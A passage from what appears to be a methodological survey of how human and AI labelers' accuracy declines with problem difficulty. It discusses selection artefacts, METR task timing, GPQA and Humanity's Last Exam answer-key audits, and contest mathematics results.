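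Using new labelers removes the illusion because their luck is independent of the first panel's. The table gives the new labelers' expected accuracy in two cases. In the first, every problem has a 70% success rate. In the second, half the problems have a 90% success rate and half have a 50% success rate.

| Right answers in the first panel | First panel's accuracy | New labelers, all problems equal | New labelers, half easy and half hard |
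|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 70% | 88% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 70% | 58% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 70% | 51% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 70% | 50% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 70% | 50% |

The first panel's curve is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether difficulty varies. The new labelers' curve is flat in the first case and falls from 88% to 50% in the second. That drop is slightly smaller than the true range because five labels are too few to sort every problem correctly. If new labelers scored below 50% on some group of problems, selection could no longer explain the result. The experimenter would have to suspect a mistake the labelers share or an error in the answer key, which would lower every panel's measured accuracy.

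Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) used a definition of this kind in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, in which lay workers marked passages in medical abstracts. A sentence was scored as difficult when the workers' markings differed from those of experts or, where no expert had marked the text, from those of a trained model. The score suited the study's purpose of deciding which sentences to send to experts, but those workers' accuracy plotted against it would have fallen by construction. Some sentences also got the maximum score because the model had marked a passage that no worker marked, and Yang and colleagues found that the model was sometimes wrong in these cases.

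They also trained a second model to predict difficulty from a sentence's text, and its predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.55 to 0.62. This offers another way to avoid the circularity, because the labels on a sentence play no part in its predicted difficulty if the model was not trained on that sentence.

In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou had students label the sentiment of 500 tweets about a presidential debate. They scored each tweet's difficulty using the students' agreement, their labeling time and the confidence of a simple classifier trained on their labels. Classifiers trained on the easy tweets did up to 6% better, which Räbiger and colleagues took as a sign that labels on easy tweets are more reliable. They may be, but some of the gain came from how difficulty was defined, since "easy"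 already meant that annotators agreed and a similar classifier was confident.

Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by the failures of one large group of models, then checked the ranking on models from the Qwen3 family, which had played no part in it. Accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

### Solving time

Solving time can measure difficulty without counting errors, because a solver can be slow without being wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has made the most extensive use of this measure, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled professionals on tasks that ranged from picking out a file in a few seconds to a full day of programming. The timing took over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. They had no human timing for 21 of the 169 tasks, so they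 estimated how long those would take.

On the shortest tasks, which took 30 seconds or less, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. On the rest, which took from about a minute to many hours, they succeeded in 286 of 558, or 51%. An appendix lists about 460 attempts instead of 558, which would make the success rate 62%. Success on the longer tasks was often below 50%.

These figures suggest that skilled people fail more on longer work, but the gap between 95% and 51% exaggerates the effect of length. Kwa and colleagues dropped five short tasks because more than one person failed them, so the labelers' own errors helped determine which short tasks were counted. People could also keep trying on some short tasks until they got the answer. In addition, METR's own staff did the short tasks, while outside contractors did the long ones.

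The contractors also gave up on some tasks, because they earned a bonus for each success and could earn more by guessing quickly or quitting when a task looked unpromising, then moving on to another. Suppose 100 people start an eight-hour task, 30 quit in the first hour, and 45 of the others succeed. The success rate is 45% of those who started and 64% of those who persisted. If all 100 had persisted, the rate might have differed from both, because the quitters may have been more likely to fail. Quitting leaves a supervisor with no label, while guessing often leaves a wrong one.

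Kwa and colleagues estimate that their contractors' success rate falls to 50% on tasks about an hour and a half long, although the contractors could be paid for up to eight hours. They think the incentives made this estimate artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues in response that even imperfect human success rates are a better standard for judging AI than a fixed target such as 50%.

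Failed attempts also distort the time measure, because METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. Suppose four people would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and everyone stops after 8. The three successes give a length of 4 hours, but if the fourth person had also finished, the length would be 5.7 hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on the longest tasks, where most people fail.

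Completion time also depends heavily on who does the task. On a handful of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On very short tasks, some of the time is unrelated to difficulty. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

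How long a task takes does not predict model failures on every benchmark either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

### Model pass rates, and whether they match human difficulty

Running many models on a question and counting the failures costs far less than recruiting people, especially when the results already exist. Kordi and colleagues took results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models per question set from a public leaderboard. Experiments with weak labelers often similarly sort questions into quarters by pass rate. The resulting ranking shows which questions were hard for those models at that time. The evidence is mixed on whether it also shows which questions are hard for people.

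Hase and colleagues compared six human measures of difficulty, including grade level, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, with one based on how much probability small models gave to the correct answer. Correlations between the measures were "fairly low", even among the human ones. Yet the accuracy of Llama 2, the model they tested, fell as difficulty increased on nearly all of them. Falling accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an experimenter has picked the right measure, because it can appear with several measures that rank problems differently.

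Ding and colleagues report the most favourable result. For three of their question sets, they estimated difficulty from model failures, then had five people vote on which problem in each pair was harder. The two rankings agreed on 94% of pairs for GSM8K, 74% for ARC and 73% for Winogrande, a set of common-sense questions. Chance agreement would be 50%. But according to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's group had searched for a subset of models whose rankings best matched human judgments, so the agreement is partly circular. The votes also measure which problems look harder to people, who may be wrong about which ones they would fail.

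The match is worse when failures are used to measure difficulty for both humans and models. Li and colleagues treated their 21 models as students and fitted Rasch's model to their answers. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with difficulty for real students at 0.39 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance test, and at 0.13 on the medical licensing questions. The low correlations are partly a ceiling effect, because model failures can't rank questions that nearly every model gets right. On the medical exam, 76% of all questions were solved by over 90% of the models. For the third of questions that students found hardest, the figure was still 70%, so human difficulty made almost no difference. On SAT mathematics the corresponding figures were 55% and 32%, which shows a modest relationship between human difficulty and model failures.

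*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, grouped 200 puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Most models were more accurate on puzzles with more correct human judgments. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles with no correct judgments and 47% of those with three. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles with no correct judgments.

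Problems that are easy for people but hard for models are rarer on exams than the reverse, but they are common in spelling puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists "data", "toon" and "papa" among the words that over 80% of people found and that models missed more than 92% of the time, although these words were clearly in the models' vocabulary. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two comparisons used somewhat different scores.

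*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares how human and model accuracy change with question difficulty. On the six trivia topics where models did worst, the accuracy of five French speakers fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance throughout. The flat model curve is partly expected, because the experimenters chose those topics for their low model scores, and a model that averages near chance on a topic has little room to decline. The human curve is more informative because it shows that people failed more often on the questions that the question-setters had rated harder.

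Humans and models also seem to find different problems hard when marking other people's work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools results on scoring pupils' short written answers and finds no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well models matched them. A weak model used in place of a person may therefore fail on different problems, even if their overall accuracy is equal.

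### Stretching and squeezing the axis

The spacing problem that Birnbaum raised for ability scales applies to nearly all these measures. Suppose a labeler's accuracy falls by 5 percentage points with each unit of true hardness, and a test contains problems at hardness 1, 2, 3, 4, 12, 13, 14 and 15. The experimenter can't see these values, so she numbers the levels 1 to 8. Accuracy on them is 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. Her graph shows a 40-point drop between levels 4 and 5, even though accuracy declines linearly with true hardness.

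Sorting questions into equal-sized groups, as Kordi and colleagues did, can have this effect whenever a set contains few problems of medium difficulty. METR's tasks have such a gap, with most of the short ones taking under 15 seconds and most of the others over 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in the models' success rates between the two groups. The gap in length may explain part of the jump, and so may the type of task, since many of the short ones are multiple choice.

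A logarithmic axis, on which each step doubles the time, can also make a steady process look like a threshold. Suppose a person has a constant risk per minute of making a fatal error, so that half of one-hour tasks fail. Success is then 50% at one hour, 25% at two, 12.5% at three and 6% at four, and a curve plotted against hours is steepest at the start and levels off. On a logarithmic axis, the same person's success rate is 99% at one minute, 92% at seven and a half, 84% at fifteen, 71% at thirty, 50% at an hour, 25% at two hours and 6% at four. That looks like a long plateau followed by a sharp drop, although the risk per minute never changes. METR's practice of timing only successful attempts would make the drop even steeper, because it understates the length of the longest tasks.

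Difficulty scores from item response theory have the opposite bias, because the fitting procedure spaces the problems so that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as closely as possible. For solvers of equal ability, the formula places a problem that half of them fail 2.2 units from one that 90% fail. A smooth decline in accuracy on this scale is therefore poor evidence of a smooth decline on any other measure of difficulty.

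Small samples of problems make all of this worse. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks have estimated lengths between one and four hours. With 14 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

Plotting the accuracy of the same labels against two measures of difficulty, such as solving time and the failure rate in a separate group, helps show whether a sharp drop depends on the measure used. If the drop appears with both measures, it probably isn't caused by how one of them spaces the problems. If it appears with only one, it is harder to interpret, because the other measure may be too rough to show it.

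## Question sets validated by experts and attempted by non-experts

Another way to study hard questions is to give the same ones to experts and non-experts. Specialists write the questions, and their answers serve as the answer key. Other specialists in the same field then try the questions, as do skilled people from other fields, who get plenty of time and full access to the web. The gap between the two groups' scores measures how much training in the field adds beyond general ability, patience and web search.

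GPQA, the best-known set of this kind, has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In results published in 2023, people who had or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average. If both groups chose evenly among the options when they didn't know the answer, as Birnbaum's guessing formula assumes, the experts knew the answer to 53% of the questions and the outsiders to 12%, so an outsider labeling such questions for training would mostly be guessing.

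GPQA's experts disagreed with the question's writer on 35% of answers, but not all of these disagreements were expert errors. Setting aside clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards raises their accuracy to 74%. The remaining 26% is a mix of other expert mistakes, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

### One point at the hard end

People who build these sets discard the questions that non-experts can answer. This makes the sets useful for testing strong models, but it removes most of the curve showing how accuracy falls as questions get harder.

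Suppose a team collects 1,000 questions. Non-experts get 90% right on the 500 easiest, 60% on the next 300 and 30% on the hardest 200. The team gives each question to two non-experts and keeps those that both get wrong, which leaves about 5 of the easy questions, 48 of the middle ones and 98 of the hard ones. A new group of non-experts would score about 42% on these 151 questions. Nobody could use that figure to work out the decline from 90% to 30%, and five easy questions are too few to measure the decline directly.

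Non-expert accuracy on a filtered question set has to be measured with new non-experts. Those whose answers were used to filter the questions will look less accurate than they are, just as labelers do when their own errors define difficulty. GPQA's Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so both groups' original scores on it partly reflect this selection rule.

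A single data point also can't show the shape of the curve. If non-experts score 95% on high-school chemistry and 34% on GPQA, their accuracy may fall steadily through undergraduate and master's-level questions, or it may drop sharply at the first question that needs a specialist. Publishing non-experts' answers to the discarded questions would help distinguish these possibilities and fill in much of the curve with little extra work.

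### Flawed solutions with experts' notes

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tests how well people and models verify solutions, rather than how well they choose answers, as in GPQA. The researchers assembled long solutions, some correct and some flawed, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Experts marked or described the errors. For some of the material, the researchers also compared human experts with five models from 2024 and early 2025 on the same tasks. The first three rows of the table give accuracy on correct and flawed material together, and the last three give the share of flawed items on which the judge named the same error as the reference expert.

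| Task | Human expert | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this program correct? | 98% | 97% | 68% |
| Does this argument reach the right verdict on a program? | 92% | 90% | 70% |
| Is this answer to a medical question correct? | 58% | 84% | 45% |
| What is wrong with this argument about a program? | 60% | 61% | 33% |
| What is wrong with this medical answer? | 34% | 66% | 5% |
| What is wrong with this argument, given that its verdict is right? | 26% | 24% | 7% |

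In the medical test, the clinician judged answers that a version of GPT-4 had written to questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Of the 222 answers, 160 were wrong according to the key. The clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 56% of the wrong ones. This was less accurate overall than rejecting every answer, which would have scored 72%.

The programming and medical tasks differ in more than difficulty, so the fall from 98% to 58% does not show how accuracy changes as problems get harder. A programmer can run the code on test cases, but a clinician has no equivalent check. The researchers also chose material that GPT-4 got wrong. People caught 98% of the bugs in programs that GPT-4 had judged correct, so they rarely made the same mistakes as the model in programming. In medicine, they either shared many of GPT-4's mistakes or were persuaded by its explanations.

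There is some evidence for the second possibility. The clinicians answered 319 questions after seeing GPT-4's answers, and they could look things up online. According to the answer key, GPT-4 was right on only 20% of the questions, but the clinicians didn't know this during the first 149. One clinician who answered every question agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of those 149 and with the key on 46%. After the researchers disclosed the model's poor record, both figures were 58%. The other clinicians agreed with the key on 54% of questions both before and after the disclosure, so this may be one person's habit. Still, if the key is right, an expert who spent a median of about half an hour per question repeated the model's mistake on roughly half of the first batch. Labels like that contain systematic errors that come from the model being supervised.

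People and models both found it harder to name an error than to notice one. Part of the drop in scores is an artefact, because a flawed argument may contain several errors and two experts may reasonably name different ones. Scores were lowest on arguments that reached the right verdict for bad reasons. A supervisor who checks only the verdict would label all of those arguments correct.

On hard science questions, the models erred by rejecting correct solutions, whereas the clinician erred by accepting wrong answers. Experts revised flawed solutions to GPQA Diamond questions so that they would fool non-experts. OpenAI's o3-mini caught 96% of these but also rejected about 45% of the correct solutions. It accepted all of the correct medical answers and 22% of the wrong ones. FindTheFlaws has no human score for the science solutions.

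Its human scores in law, surgery and Lojban are between 90% and 92%, but they cover only sentences on which the original reviewers agreed. In one sample of 204 sentences about surgery, two reviewers agreed on 168, and the majority vote of three new clinicians matched them on 91% of those. If that vote had been right on half of the other 36, its accuracy on the whole sample would have been about 84%. Removing disputed items makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the items on which experts are most likely to fail.

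### A filter that lets wrong keys through

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents a much harder set of 2,500 questions from across the academic subjects. Models, rather than non-experts, attempted the questions, and a question could enter the set only if leading models failed it. HLE therefore gives no point on a human accuracy curve, but it has turned out to be very informative about the accuracy of the experts who write answer keys.

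Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. The models will fail nearly all of those 50, since they would have to make the writer's exact mistake to pass. If the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, then 190 of those remain. The final set has 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong keys, up from 5%. Better models raise this share further. If they correctly answer 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those remain, and more than half of the final set has wrong keys.

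The rule behind GPQA Diamond works in the opposite direction. Suppose each expert validator has a 65% chance of matching a correct key and a 10% chance of repeating the writer's mistake when the key is wrong. Two independent validators will both match a correct key 42% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time, so the rule removes almost all wrong keys. Those that remain will mostly be on questions where the whole field shares a misconception.

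HLE's human reviewers could have removed the bad questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to check the answer fully.

### What the audits found

The Decoder's figure comes from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, which used human review and AI analysis to look for conflicts between HLE's answers and the published literature. Phan and colleagues later had experts recheck a sample of questions from all subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning in physics, found wrong answers while preparing its test questions. The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (2026), in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked the whole set with two outside teams of experts, in-house adjudicators and several models.

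Some studies have also audited older questions. Recchia and colleagues checked the GPQA and MedQA questions they used. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, rechecked the answer key for every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right.

| Questions | Reviewers | Found wrong | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from HLE, all subjects (Phan and colleagues) | subject experts | 15.4% (experts disagreed with the key) | no separate figure |
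| HLE biology and chemistry (FutureHouse, in The Decoder) | people and AI tools | about 29% wrong or misleading | no separate figure |
| 99 from HLE physics (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*) | the study's own team | 16% | no separate figure |
| All 2,500 in HLE (Zhai and colleagues) | experts, mostly with master's degrees or PhDs, plus models | 46% revised, including changes to the worked solution alone | 28% |
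| 198 in GPQA Diamond (Recchia and colleagues) | 20 experts, 17 with PhDs | no separate figure | 3.5% |
| 319 from MedQA, mostly ones GPT-4 failed (Recchia and colleagues) | two clinicians per question | no separate figure | 30% |
| 25 from a high-school statistics exam (*Beyond Accuracy*) | the study's own team, low-scoring questions only | 8% | none |

Much of the variation comes from what each audit counts. In biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at about 18%, or at 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement. The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's. A conflict with a published paper is also weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it may seem, because papers can be wrong and often contradict each other.

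The 46% from Zhai and colleagues should be interpreted with the most care, because it includes questions whose answer was right but whose worked solution needed repair, which does not affect scores. Their model results give a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on text-only questions where they changed the question or the answer, and by 10 points on the full set. Dividing 10 by 38 implies that the altered questions make up about 26% of the set, if accuracy on the other questions did not change. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models in their table. This estimate still differs from the share of wrong answers, because it includes questions changed to repair notation or add missing conditions, and it excludes any wrong answers among the 689 questions that the reviewers could not settle.

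Some of the wrong answer keys are plain mistakes. One gave the reticular formation as the site of damage in a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye, and the reviewers corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus is. Others are more debatable. One question was about an algorithm in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the target accepts when the two models are identical. The original answer was less than always, because different hardware routines round numbers differently. The reviewers changed it to always, which is correct for the algorithm as defined, though an engineer who had watched real systems run might have defended the old key.

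Questions can also have more than one good answer. The physics study's team dropped 11 of 90 questions during preparation for faults such as this. One question, about metal fatigue, required a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a solver could reason flawlessly and still be marked wrong.

The share still in dispute depends heavily on the subject. Among HLE questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, about 37% of the mathematics answers were wrong, and few were undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers could not decide on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers. The repair stage covered only fields in which reviewers could settle answers objectively, and much of the rest was classed as uncertain. The 28% therefore reflects the limits of the audit as well as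 real disagreement among experts.

The 97 disputed MedQA questions are those on which neither clinician gave the keyed answer. One clinician agreed with the key on 52% of questions and the other on about 54%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 71 questions. The excess could come from wrong keys, unusually hard questions or GPT-4's influence on both clinicians. Recchia and colleagues suggest another explanation, that most of the clinicians trained in Britain and the exam is based on American practice. It would help to know how often the two clinicians chose the same non-keyed answer, since two people who don't know the answer will often pick different wrong options.

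Several cleaned-up versions of these sets now exist. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of HLE biology and chemistry questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original HLE among its legacy tests and now uses HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Recchia and colleagues marked the seven disputed GPQA questions as unreliable and changed the answer options on 19 others, usually because their experts could not argue convincingly for any of the wrong options.

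### Whether wrong keys gather in the hardest questions

Harder questions are likely to have more wrong keys, because the people who write keys are supervisors too and can also be expected to make more mistakes as difficulty rises. However, the audits are poor evidence for this. They found wrong keys on 15% of HLE questions and 3.5% of GPQA Diamond questions, but HLE's filter lets wrong keys through while GPQA Diamond's blocks them, so the rates could differ even if difficulty had no effect. The GPQA reviewers also saw the official explanation before giving their opinion, which probably made them more likely to agree with the key.

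Audits that inspect only the questions models fail have a more serious problem. Like HLE's filter, they select for wrong answer keys. If 5% of keys are wrong at every level of difficulty and models correctly answer 80% of the questions with correct keys, then about 21% of the questions they appear to fail will have wrong keys. An auditor who ranks difficulty by model failure will conclude that errors are concentrated among hard questions, even though most of the questions with wrong keys may be easy ones that models appear to fail because the key rejects the right answer.

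*Beyond Accuracy* found such a case. Its two wrong answer keys were in the high-school exam, and it found none in an introductory college exam or a doctoral one. But the doctoral exam had only eight multiple-choice questions, and even at the high-school exam's error rate of 8%, there would be about an even chance of finding no errors among eight questions.

The HLE repairs support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the altered questions under the old key and 52% after the changes, compared with an estimated 40% or so on the rest of the set. By this estimate, all seven models did at least as well on the repaired questions as on the others. So the faulty questions looked much harder than average but may have been slightly easier. This inference is weaker because models supplied some of the candidate repairs, which would tend to raise models' scores on the repaired versions, and because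 the rest of the set includes the disputed questions, where wrong keys may still be lowering scores.

Checking only the questions that models are marked wrong on also misses the key errors that matter most for supervision. If a key repeats a mistake from a popular textbook, models that learned from the textbook will give the same wrong answer, and the auditor will never look at the question. To find out whether wrong keys become more common as questions get harder, auditors would have to group questions by a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the key, such as solving time, and draw a random sample from each level. They would also have to work out the answers before seeing the key or the models' results.

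### What a 10% error rate does to a score

Suppose the answer key to 1,000 four-option questions is wrong on 100 of them. A good labeler is truly right 95% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time, and both spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. On the 900 questions with a correct key, the good labeler matches the key 855 times. On the other 100, her 95 correct answers count as errors, and one or two of her five mistakes match the key. Her measured accuracy is 85.7%, and the poor labeler's is 38%.

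The poor labeler matches the key on 360 of the sound questions. He makes 60 mistakes on the badly keyed ones, and about 20 of those match the key, so he scores 38%. The general rule is

measured accuracy = 0.9 × true accuracy + 0.1 × (1 - true accuracy) / 3

Errors in the answer key lower the good labeler's measured accuracy by 9 percentage points and the poor labeler's by 2. They also nearly triple the good labeler's apparent error rate, from 5% to 14%. Someone who guesses at random scores 25% with or without the errors.

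The rule fails if the key's author and the labelers make the same mistakes. Suppose the poor labeler chooses the key's wrong answer on 60 of the 100 badly keyed questions and the right answer on 20. His measured accuracy is 42%, although his true accuracy is 38%. Shared mistakes can reverse the order of the two labelers on the hardest questions. Suppose the key is wrong on 40 of the hardest 100. A good labeler who is right 80% of the time scores about 51%. A poor labeler who gets half of the 60 correctly keyed questions right and chooses the key's wrong answer on 24 of the other 40 scores 54%.

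Errors in the answer key can also make accuracy appear to fall with difficulty when it doesn't. If the key is wrong on 1% of the easiest questions and 20% of the hardest, a labeler who never makes a mistake will score 99% on the easiest and 80% on the hardest. Her measured errors will also look systematic, because every other perfect labeler will be marked wrong on the same questions.

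## Graded mathematics problems and proofs

Mathematics is a good subject for measuring how labeling accuracy falls as problems get harder. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in *AI in math* that computers can check mathematical answers automatically and that the hardest problems reach the frontier of human knowledge. Textbooks and contests already sort problems by difficulty, so an experimenter can rank problems without using her labelers' mistakes. Large contests also publish how tens of thousands of people answered each question.

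Marking a final answer against a key gets only slightly harder as problems get harder. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini, a small model, was given the correct answers and marked another model's solutions. Its marks matched those of human annotators on 94.8% of Chinese school problems and 93.4% of olympiad problems. Difficulty matters a great deal when labelers have no key, because they have to solve the problems themselves.

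### The five levels of MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, following the website Art of Problem Solving. The first questions of the AMC 8, a contest for pupils up to eighth grade, are often level 1, while questions from the AIME, an invitational exam, are level 5. The levels rank difficulty within each of seven subjects, so a level 3 prealgebra problem may be easier than a level 2 precalculus problem.

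Hendrycks and colleagues tested human accuracy on only six university students, who had an hour to solve 20 random problems and did all calculations by hand. They got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right. The lowest score came from a student who dislikes mathematics, and one of the two highest came from a three-time olympiad gold medallist whose only mistakes were arithmetic slips. Combining the answers of several such solvers would remove most slips. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report scores by difficulty level, and 20 random problems would include only about two at level 1.

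Accuracy by level is easier to find for weak models. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models and measured 67.1% accuracy at level 1 and 17.9% at level 5. It counted correct answers in the wrong format as failures, so both figures understate how often the models answered correctly. If formatting failures were equally common at every level, they would lower both figures by the same factor, and accuracy at level 5 would still be about a quarter of accuracy at level 1.

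Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, treated levels 1 to 3 as problems that people can label and levels 4 and 5 as problems that they can't. They trained a model with seven billion parameters in three ways:

| Training | Accuracy, levels 1–3 | Accuracy, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions from levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Solutions from all five levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
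| Solutions from levels 1–3, then reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% |

During reinforcement learning, an evaluator trained only on the easy levels scored the model's steps. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the standard error is about 2 percentage points and the three scores on hard problems are indistinguishable. Better training raised accuracy on easy problems by up to 10 points but barely changed it on hard ones, so accuracy fell more steeply as difficulty increased.

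The evaluator was more useful for choosing among many attempts at the same problem. Sun and colleagues found that its advantage over a plain majority vote was larger on the hard levels, even though its training labels only went up to level 3. A verifier's accuracy may therefore fall more slowly than a solver's.

The plain votes also test for systematic error. A larger model, with 34 billion parameters and the same training on easy problems, got 32.2% of problems right on a single attempt. Its most common answer was right 42.6% of the time with 16 attempts and 43.4% with 256. Voting removed some random error, but going beyond 16 attempts added little, and the most common answer was still wrong on more than half of the problems.

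He and colleagues measured four other weak models on about 42,000 hard problems, some of them from MATH's top two levels. The models got 82% to 91% of final answers wrong. These error rates are probably higher than on typical problems of this kind, because they kept only problems on which the stronger GPT-4o failed at least once in three tries. In samples of 60 wrong solutions per model, 30% to 63% of steps were faulty, compared with 12% for GPT-4o mini.

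Leading models now score too high on MATH for it to distinguish between them. The best average score was 6.9% in 2021. In January 2026, Vals AI's *MATH 500* listed Gemini 3 Pro first, with 96.4% on a 500-problem subset. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI plotted models against a difficulty scale for contest problems. In 2025, when GPT-5 was the strongest public model, accuracy was above 95% on problems rated up to 5, and GPT-5 scored at least 67% on those rated 6 to 7. Models have since been tried on research proofs.

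### A human accuracy curve from contest results

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AMC contests. Each has 25 five-option questions, ordered roughly from easy to hard, and the MAA has published the share of entrants who chose each option. Its table for the 2010 AMC 8 covers 153,211 students. The MAA's *Analysis of the 2011 AMC 10 A Results* also gives figures for three other contests for older students, the AMC 10 B, 12 A and 12 B. According to the MAA's *Grand Statistics 2011 AMC 10 A Results*, 70,919 students officially took the AMC 10 A.

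The table shows averages for groups of five questions. The last column gives the number of questions, across all five contests, on which some single wrong option was more popular than the right one.

| Questions | AMC 8: right | AMC 10 A: right | AMC 10 A: left blank | AMC 10 A: right, among those who answered | Wrong option in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 71% | 70% | 13% | 80% | 0 of 25 |
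| 6–10 | 39% | 38% | 24% | 51% | 4 of 25 |
| 11–15 | 38% | 38% | 37% | 60% | 6 of 25 |
| 16–20 | 28% | 24% | 48% | 46% | 8 of 25 |
| 21–25 | 23% | 8% | 70% | 27% | 13 of 25 |

Accuracy on the AMC 8 falls quickly over the early questions and then flattens out just above the chance level of 20%. There is no convincing threshold in this decline. Accuracy drops from 74% on question 6 to 32% on question 7 but is back at 61% on question 11, so position in the contest is only a rough guide to difficulty. Individual pupils may still have sharp limits that don't show up in the average.

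The AMC 10 A is a case where labelers can decline to answer. A blank earned 1.5 points and a correct answer 6, so students who couldn't rule out any option were better off leaving the question blank. On the last five questions, 70% of responses were blank, and 27% of the rest were correct. If the blanks had been random guesses, overall accuracy would have been about 22%.

The last column is the best evidence here on systematic error. The most popular answer was always right on the first five questions of each contest, but it was wrong on 13 of the 25 questions that made up the last five of each. On those 13, a vote among tens of thousands of students would have produced the wrong label.

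Some of these errors are easy to explain. In question 12 of the AMC 8, a bag holds 500 balls, 80% of them red, and students must find how many red balls to remove so that 75% of the remaining balls are red. The answer is 100, which 25% of students chose. But 43% chose 25, which is 5% of 500, because they forgot that removing red balls also shrinks the total.

The count of 31 questions exaggerates the role of such traps, though. If students knew nothing about a question and had slight preferences among the options, the right option would be the most popular only about one time in five. Many of the late questions look like this. On question 25 of the AMC 10 A, 83% of students left it blank and every option got between 2% and 4%. The count also includes a few problems twice, because the AMC 10 and 12 share some.

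On 12 questions, a wrong option led the right one by at least five percentage points, which guessing can't explain. All but one of these questions come after question 10. On question 13 of the AMC 12 A, 35% of students chose one wrong option and 8% chose the right one. Only 13% of those who answered were right, which is below chance. Students favored wrong options in the middle of the contests as well as at the end, so the hardest questions don't necessarily have the most systematic error.

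The MAA's tables combine all entrants, so they don't show whether the strongest students choose the same wrong options, which would be useful to know. The organisers of a small contest at SVSU, a university in Michigan, noticed that some students guessed randomly on harder questions, so they also published the answers of the top 20% separately.

### Judging whether a short proof is valid

A correct final answer can come from a bad argument. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read solutions to contest problems in which models had reached the right answer. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. A supervisor has to read the arguments and rely on her own judgment to catch the bad ones.

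*Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes a 2012 experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they judged whether arguments were valid. Every mathematician rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, while the undergraduates rejected them about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. The undergraduates also spent more of their time on the formulas, while the mathematicians spent more checking whether each step followed from the one before. On arguments whose validity was debatable, the two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly.

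Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether one purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and found substantial disagreement even on this elementary material. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, so a panel's majority verdict could depend on who is on it. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it.

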